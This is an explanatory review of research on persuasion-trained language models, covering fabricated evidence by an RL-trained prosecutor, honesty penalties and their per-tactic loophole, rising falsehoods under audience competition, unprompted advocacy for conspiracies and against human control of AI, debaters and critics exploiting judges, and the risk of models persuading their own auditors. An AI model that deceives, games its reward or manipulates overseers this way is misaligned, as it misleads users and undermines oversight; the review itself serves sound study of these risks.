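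The classification of tactics is also debatable. The 31 tactics counted as acceptable include putting listeners under time pressure and making something seem scarce. Many people would call these manipulative, but the experiment's totals leave them out.

### Lying or hallucinating?

A fabricated claim is deception if the model recognises that it has no support, and hallucination if the model doesn't. To tell them apart, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each persuader before training, halfway through and at the end. They then showed each version of the persuader the evidence and asked it whether the claims were true.

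The researchers asked in two ways. In the first, the model saw only the case and the claim. In the second, they replayed the trial up to just before the fabrication and had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise as false than early ones, but trained models were worse at this than untrained models when given the same claims. All versions made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when asked directly. The researchers conclude that the fabrications include both deception and hallucination.

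When a prosecutor calls a false claim true, it may have failed to notice the error or may still be lying to win the case, and the test can't show how often each happened. The trained models may also have become more inclined to answer "true" to anything. Because every claim in the test was false, this would look like a failure to recognise fabrications. Including real evidence in the test would have revealed the habit.

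In a later experiment, the researchers also trained the models to tell real evidence from fabricated evidence. Some of the fabricated items were real ones with one detail changed. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but they used nearly as many misaligned tactics as before. This suggests that failing to recognise false claims was not the main cause of the fabrication.

### Instructions, examples and penalties

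Wei and colleagues first gave the persuader a list of permitted and forbidden tactics. Before any RL, this reduced the number of misaligned tactics by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one.

Next, they added supervised fine-tuning on 614 transcripts in which the auditor had found no misaligned tactics. The reductions were 19.2% and 27.2% when the transcripts came from the model itself, and 45.1% and 16.4% when they came from GPT-5.4-mini.

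Most of this benefit faded when the models were then trained only to change beliefs. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then immediately used it. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still behaved better than the others.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned tactic that the auditor found in a trial:

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned tactics

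With the penalty, a tactic was worth using only if it raised the court's belief by more than 0.3. After 200 steps, the models used 56.7% and 55.3% fewer misaligned tactics. Combining the penalty with examples from GPT-5.4-mini gave the largest reductions, 72.1% and 60.5%.

The models' persuasiveness increased less when training included the honesty penalty. Training with the penalty but no examples increased their effect on the court by 27.3% and 26.0%, and adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples brought the gains to 31.0% and 48.5%. Training for belief change alone had increased the effect by about 76% and 132%, though from a different starting prompt.

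The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. One likely reason is that it applied once to each kind of tactic rather than to each lie. A prosecutor that invented one witness lost 0.3 and could then invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim would close that loophole.

The auditor both set the penalty and measured its success, so a model could have scored well by learning to mislead in ways the auditor missed. The human check gives some reassurance, because two of the four models it sampled had trained with the penalty, but a check of 30 transcripts could easily miss a subtle change.

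Other work also suggests that a written rule is easier to override than training. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) told GPT-4o not to produce propaganda, then asked it to write propaganda articles. Their classifier labelled 99% of the articles as propaganda, about the same share as without the rule.

They then fine-tuned a Llama model to prefer neutral articles to propagandistic ones about the same subject. All three methods they tried significantly reduced propaganda. The most effective was ORPO, which trains a model to imitate good examples and penalizes bad ones in a single stage. But they did not then train these models to persuade, and in Wei and colleagues' experiment it was persuasion training that undid the effect of the good examples.

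Training a model towards a goal that rewards deception doesn't always make it more deceptive. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with an incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time before training. Training towards business goals raised this rate by at most 8 points, which could be chance, though the effect might have been clearer with more training. One form of fine-tuning for honesty cut the rate to 40%.

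Fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception raised the success rate of lies in a control condition from 41% to about 76%, whether the training favoured business goals or honesty. Training can therefore make a model's lies more convincing even when it is meant to discourage lying.

### Selling, campaigning and posting

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when models compete for an audience. They trained Qwen and Llama models with about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

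For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the winning message. In the more successful version, it also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices.

This resembles SFT on successful conversations, which achieved little in the *Science* study. But here the same audience judged both messages, so neither could do better just because its audience was easier to persuade.

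The table shows the results of the more successful version on new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o checked each message against its source for false or misleading content.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
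| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six cases and fell in one. Some of the falsehoods were small but clear. One pitch said a watch case was silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

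Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, by about 3 percentage points for Qwen and 2 for Llama. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2%.

The paper's abstract makes the changes sound larger by reporting relative increases. It reports 14.0% more deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% increase in sales, but deceptive pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6% of Llama's total, or about three more among the 1,024 test products. The sales and deception figures also come from different versions of the training. The abstract's election figures likewise pair one model's gain with another's harms. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation is more substantial, at about 49 false posts instead of 17, but Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

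Here too, falsehood looks mostly like a by-product of training rather than a cause of the gains. If an extra 0.3% of Llama's pitches were misleading, those pitches could have added at most 0.3 percentage points to its win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, almost all of the improvement must have come from something else.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the trained Llama and one by the untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same rate as simulated customers. This is evidence that practice on simulated listeners can make a model more appealing to people. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and El and Zou didn't measure what they bought.

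### Persuading without being asked

A model trained to persuade might also try to persuade people when nobody has asked it to. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Persuasion* with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned it on about a thousand truthful arguments about mild topics. These came from the same Anthropic dataset that Dalmiere and colleagues used, after removing the 280 arguments that deliberately included false claims.

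Simulated users then told the model that they doubted a claim. The model's instructions did not mention persuasion. Another model judged whether the first reply tried to convince the user that the claim was true.

| Type of claim | Attempts before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
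| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

Training on truthful arguments about harmless subjects made the model much more likely to argue for conspiracy theories. In one case, it told a user who condemned kidnapping and torture that such measures might sometimes be necessary.

The model may have learned to defend any claim that appears in a conversation, rather than a general tendency to persuade. Each prompt in its training data was a claim, and each response argued for it. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new text is about. Comparing this model with one fine-tuned on a thousand neutral texts would help separate these explanations.

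Chang and colleagues measured attempts to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have been convinced. They used one small model, one dataset and no human check of the judge. The judge also ignored arguments against a claim, so if a model had started debunking conspiracy theories, that would not have counted in its favor.

Adjusting the model's internal activity towards traits such as evil or flattery while it wrote did not reliably increase unprompted persuasion, and neither did adjusting it towards persuasion itself. Fine-tuning the model on examples of an evil character did increase unprompted persuasion, raising the rate of attempts to promote conspiracy theories from 23% to 70%.

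Ordinary assistants already use a good deal of persuasion without being asked, depending on how it is defined. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) examined five models in everyday conversations where users wanted information or advice, and found persuasive strategies in virtually every conversation, mostly appeals to logic and figures. By that standard, someone who gives a reason for their advice is persuading, and many users would want the reason. The more worrying result in Chang and colleagues' experiment is the change in what the model argued for.

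### What an opponent changes

In debate experiments, more persuasive models have sometimes helped judges find the truth. In this kind of experiment, two models read the same story and argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hasn't read the story picks an answer from their arguments alone (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*). In the best-known example, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by generating several replies and choosing the most convincing, much as the reward model did in the *Science* study. Judges then chose the right answer more often.

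The same method can lower accuracy in one setting and raise it in another because a debate always has someone arguing for the truth. Suppose instead that a single persuader argues for the right answer in half of its conversations and the wrong one in the other half, and convinces the judge 60% of the time in both. The judge is right in 60% of the first half and 40% of the second, an average of 50%. If training raises the persuader's success rate to 80%, the judge is right 80% and 20% of the time, and the average is still 50%.

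In a debate, training improves both sides, so the judge benefits if the side with the right answer improves more. The side with the right answer has some natural advantages, because it can quote the story and point out what its opponent has made up. If it wins 60% of debates before training and 70% afterwards, the judge's accuracy rises by 10 points.

That advantage depends on the debaters knowing more than the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and report that debate has not consistently beaten letting the judge answer alone when the debaters and the judge have the same information. An early study found that short debates did not help judges who lacked full access to the text.

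In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues had people judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When judges questioned a single persuader, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, close to the 50% in the example above.

The gain from debate is weak evidence that debate helps judges find the right answer. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The percentages match a group of 92 judges, which is too few to distinguish a final score of 57.6% from guessing. Judges who started at 41.3% would also have improved, to about 50%, if debate had confused them so thoroughly that they guessed. The experiment also didn't train the debaters, so it tests the debate format rather than persuasion training.

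Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares four ways of having weaker models oversee stronger ones. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method became less reliable as the stronger model improved.

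### Training a persuader and its critic together

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, directly tested the effect of having an opponent during training. They trained a Google Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was right. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

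In the first version, the model trained alone to convince the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

In the second version, the same model also learned to play a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This made wrong solutions risky for the author, because the critic got a higher reward for exposing them.

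With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up as training continued. Peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between rewarding persuasion and rewarding correct answers.

The critic could cheat too. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. An opponent therefore protects the judge only if the rules don't reward the opponent's own tricks. Carro and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

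### Does training for persuasion generalise better?

Reedi and colleagues compared rewarding persuasion with rewarding truth. They improved the prompts that told debaters how to argue, without changing the model's weights. They started with 35 prompts in seven families, including logic, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 rounds, they had the prompts compete, discarded the worse half and used a language model to write variations on the rest.

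One set of rules favored prompts whose debater won, whichever answer it defended. The other favored prompts whose two debaters led the judge to the right answer. In 10 of 12 comparisons, accuracy dropped less between training questions and new ones for prompts selected for winning than for the others, and the difference was as large as 14 percentage points.

A method can have a smaller drop without performing better on new questions. If one method scores 90% in training and 75% on new questions, and another scores 76% and 75%, the first drops 15 points and the second drops 1, but both do equally well on new questions. The truth-seeking prompts often did better in training, which explains part of their larger drop. Still, the persuasion prompts frequently matched or beat them on new questions too. But some tests used as few as three training questions, and with so few, almost any method that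 aims directly at the right answer will memorise it. With 100 training questions and a medium-sized model, the truth-seeking prompts had a slightly smaller drop than the persuasion prompts.

The experiment also shows that deception can survive competition. In one run shown in the paper, prompts based on logic led for most of the 20 rounds, but prompts descended from deceptive instructions such as "You invent data" overtook them in the last two. For this reason, Reedi and colleagues warn against using persuasion as the only goal.

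The prosecutor at the Old Bailey had no opponent, and its listener believed everything it presented. Adding a defence lawyer with the same list of evidence would show how much of the fabrication depends on the missing opponent and the credulous listener. If the prosecutor invented a surveillance video, the defence could point out that it isn't on the list, and the court could check.

An opponent has less to use against a persuader on many political questions. For example, whether Britain should raise the pension age has no correct answer against which to check the judge's choice. The factual claims on each side can still be checked, so training could penalise false ones, but a persuader could mislead by making only the true claims that suit its case.

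## What risks follow, and how large are they outside experiments?

Training can make a model more persuasive but sometimes less truthful. How much harm such a model does depends on who uses it, whether people will talk to it and how long they stay persuaded. Experiments provide little evidence about the first two, because researchers choose the persuader and pay the listeners.

### What it takes to build a persuader

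The main misuse concern is small open models, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg says very small models can be "fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". That is slightly misleading, because most of the small Llama model's improvement came from the reward model, which was a version of GPT-4o.

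Good data is harder to get than a small model. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate that it costs about $2.39 to get someone on a survey site to talk to a chatbot. At that price, the reward model's 56,283 training conversations would come to about $135,000, which is a lot for a lone fraudster but very little for a government or a national campaign.

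The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to avoid releasing this data. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations from the 2026 contests between people and AI, along with their code and measures such as the number of claims in each conversation. They couldn't share the other transcripts under an AISI policy, because transcripts often contain personal data and, when labelled with each listener's change of opinion, could help someone train a persuader. Without them, other researchers can't check the claim counts or look for other explanations of the AI's lead. The policy also does little to stop anyone who can afford to collect their own data.

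Companies that run popular chatbots have far more conversations than any research team. They usually don't know how much a user's opinion changed, but they could find out by asking a short question before and after some chats.

Fraudsters may not need special training. Clubic's *Scam : les chabots IA sont maintenant plus convaincants que les humains* describes an experiment in which 22 volunteers spent a week exchanging messages with chatbots or people acting out the trust-building stage of a romance scam. At the end, the partner asked the volunteer to download an app or play an online game. Nearly half agreed when a chatbot asked, compared with 18% when a person did. With so few volunteers, that gap amounts to about six decisions at most, and downloading an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

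The same researchers interviewed 145 former workers at scam centres, who said they already used AI to polish messages, translate and create fake identities. A chatbot could also hold many more conversations at once than a worker, which may matter more to a scam centre than any gain in persuasiveness.

In December 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale. Hackenburg and colleagues have since cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with the public. These reports don't show whether the conversations persuade people.

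### Who gains influence

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. The richest campaigns, companies and governments could buy the best systems and use them in place of human persuaders. Even if everyone could buy the same systems, the developers would still decide which positions those systems could be used to promote.

Those companies also have an audience already. AISI surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. Slanted answers from a popular assistant could reach these people without anyone paying for an advertisement.

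Cheap persuasion could also give more people influence. A small charity that can't afford professional fundraisers could use the kind of model that beat them in the donation experiment. But if every charity did so, some of the money would probably move from one cause to another.

Listeners may benefit too. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as web searches did. But a persuader selects claims that favor one side, and some of them may be false. In the most persuasive conversations of the *Science* study, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

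Whether listeners end up better informed depends on what they would otherwise have heard, since much human campaigning is also selective or misleading. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Even accurate claims may not help listeners if the claims come too fast to think about.

### Getting people to talk

Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. David Rand, who worked on several of the main experiments, also thinks it is hard to get people to engage, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

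Chen and colleagues measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat with one, and 55 people typed at least one message. They then offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

The researchers also compared the cost of persuading people by chatbot and by video advertisement. Each chatbot conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68. They assumed that one conversation in 20 would win a lasting supporter for the policy, so persuading one person would cost $48 to $74. They estimated $100 for video. Simon and Hedrih (2026, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*) both repeat this comparison, but it depends on treating the two methods very differently.

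Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in the experiment would survive in a real YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest answer, 1%:

cost per person persuaded = cost per view / (effect in experiment × share that survives) = $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

With the median answer, the cost falls to about $7. The chatbot's figure is based on the assumption that its full effect persists outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and the comparison is poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

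In the same paper, since published in a Cambridge University Press journal, chatbots persuaded people no better than a human on video. In the first experiment, with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.35 for a three-minute video of a teacher. In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

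The instructions may have made the chatbots less persuasive. Chen and colleagues based the instructions on training materials for canvassers and emphasised listening and rapport. In the *Science* study, a deep canvassing prompt did worse than simply asking the model to be persuasive.

Newer models were more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on the same immigration policy. The chatbots raised the share of people supporting it by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They also wrote more than twice as many words per conversation as the earlier chatbots, so the improvement may not come only from better models. Telling them to use facts and evidence gave no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from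 17.1 points to 12.7. An instruction that works best for one model may work poorly for another.

A more persuasive chatbot can still only persuade people who are willing to talk to it. Listeners in the 2026 contests typically talked for 14 minutes, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour. Getting people to start may be harder than keeping them talking. Participants in the *Science* study could collect their fee after two turns but averaged seven.

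### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI models' effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). Hackenburg and colleagues measured the later effect by surveying 2,782 listeners again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance.

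Opinions seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of an effect disappeared every month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but about 14% of the AI's effect was still there at the follow-up. Perhaps most people drift back while a few keep their new view. (The two studies used different models and issues, so this comparison is rough.)

Changes in behaviour may be even less durable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave its participants another £1 and asked how much they wanted to donate. The earlier conversation with either the AI or a canvasser no longer made a detectable difference.

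Fading matters less when people will decide soon. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on experiments before elections in three countries. According to Rand, about one in ten opposition supporters in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. Rand also says that a third of the persuasive effect in the United States remained after a month. A campaign could hold its chatbot conversations in the week before the vote, though its opponents could do the same.

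These results all come from one or a few conversations. People who use a chatbot every day could hear the same argument many times, and researchers don't yet know whether that would make the effects last longer or grow.

### Opinions and political action

People can also act without changing their minds much. In the first of Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, conversations with AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points, and participants gave about 8p more from their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In the second, the conversations increased signing by 19.7 percentage points but support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations.

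The second experiment compared eight strategies, one of which combined the other seven. The combination worked best, increasing signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act came second, at 21.2 points, and giving facts about the issue came last, at 16.2 points.

Since most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, a campaign could use AI to get more of its existing supporters to act. A safety test that measured only opinions would miss this effect.

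Every strategy worked fairly well, so the researchers suspect that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour is getting people into a conversation at all. Signing a petition is easy, and the experiments don't show whether AI could get people to do something harder, such as getting vaccinated.

### People whose job is to listen

Limited attention does little to protect the people who check AI systems, because reading what a model writes is their job. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a model with goals its developers did not intend could use persuasion on its auditors.

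A milder form of this has already happened without any such goals. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval became better at getting raters to accept wrong answers. Auditors have some advantages over those raters, since they can take more time, run their own tests and expect a model's account to be wrong.

Persuading a few auditors could be enough to get an unsafe model released. The effect wouldn't need to last for months, since a release is hard to undo. The survey experiments are weak evidence about this risk, because their listeners were members of the public discussing policies they could not check. In a more relevant test, professional auditors would review flawed work defended by models with and without persuasion training, and researchers would count how many flaws the auditors let through.

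### What companies have promised

An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. OpenAI's evidence on persuasion was sometimes weak. Chen and colleagues point out that the company rated its o1 model a medium risk based mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were.

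OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle it through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks to research.

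The framework may change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it after a model called Astra came close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still links to the April 2025 version.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, with an exploratory threshold that it later applied to Gemini 3 Pro. An exploratory threshold is a weaker commitment than the thresholds for better-understood risks.

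Developers' guidelines for model behavior also cover influence. OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, lists honesty and human agency among them. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

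These principles don't stop a model from arguing for a policy when someone tells it to. Chen and colleagues tested four commercial models in August 2025, and all four agreed to do so in every conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, released after Anthropic's constitution, also argued for the petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a scam chatbot, but it would be much harder to apply to a campaign chatbot that makes a one-sided case with mostly true claims, because someone would have to show both deception and significant harm.

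The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed, and so has agreed to assess a risk it no longer tracks in its own framework. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it identifies such systemic risks.

The code's safety rules would not cover a small persuasive model. They apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, training the small Llama model took about 7.5 × 10²³, less than a tenth of that. The ban on manipulative systems applies to systems of any size, but it is hard to enforce against an anonymous operator abroad.

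Requiring chatbots to say that they are AI may not help much either. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

### Training people to resist

Another approach is to train the listeners. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built an online tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and pick the response that would earn more reward. Along the way they see how a model can learn to persuade with emotional appeals and personal details.

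The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular reason, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain options.

People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted. If 50 in 100 people would have complied without the tutorial, about 37 would comply after it. The result was barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval ranging from almost no effect to about two-thirds lower odds.

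Success rates fell for all three chatbots, including the one raising money for charity. The tutorial may therefore have made people warier of AI in general without helping them tell a good request from a bad one. Fan and colleagues see a hint of better judgement in how much people gave. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the comparison group ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But the groups were small, and the tutorial also affected who agreed to pay, so these averages compare different kinds of people.

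A defence that makes people refuse everything would also deprive them of the benefits of persuasive AI, such as good advice about a vaccine. The chatbots made their requests soon after the tutorial warned people about manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would still be as cautious a month later.
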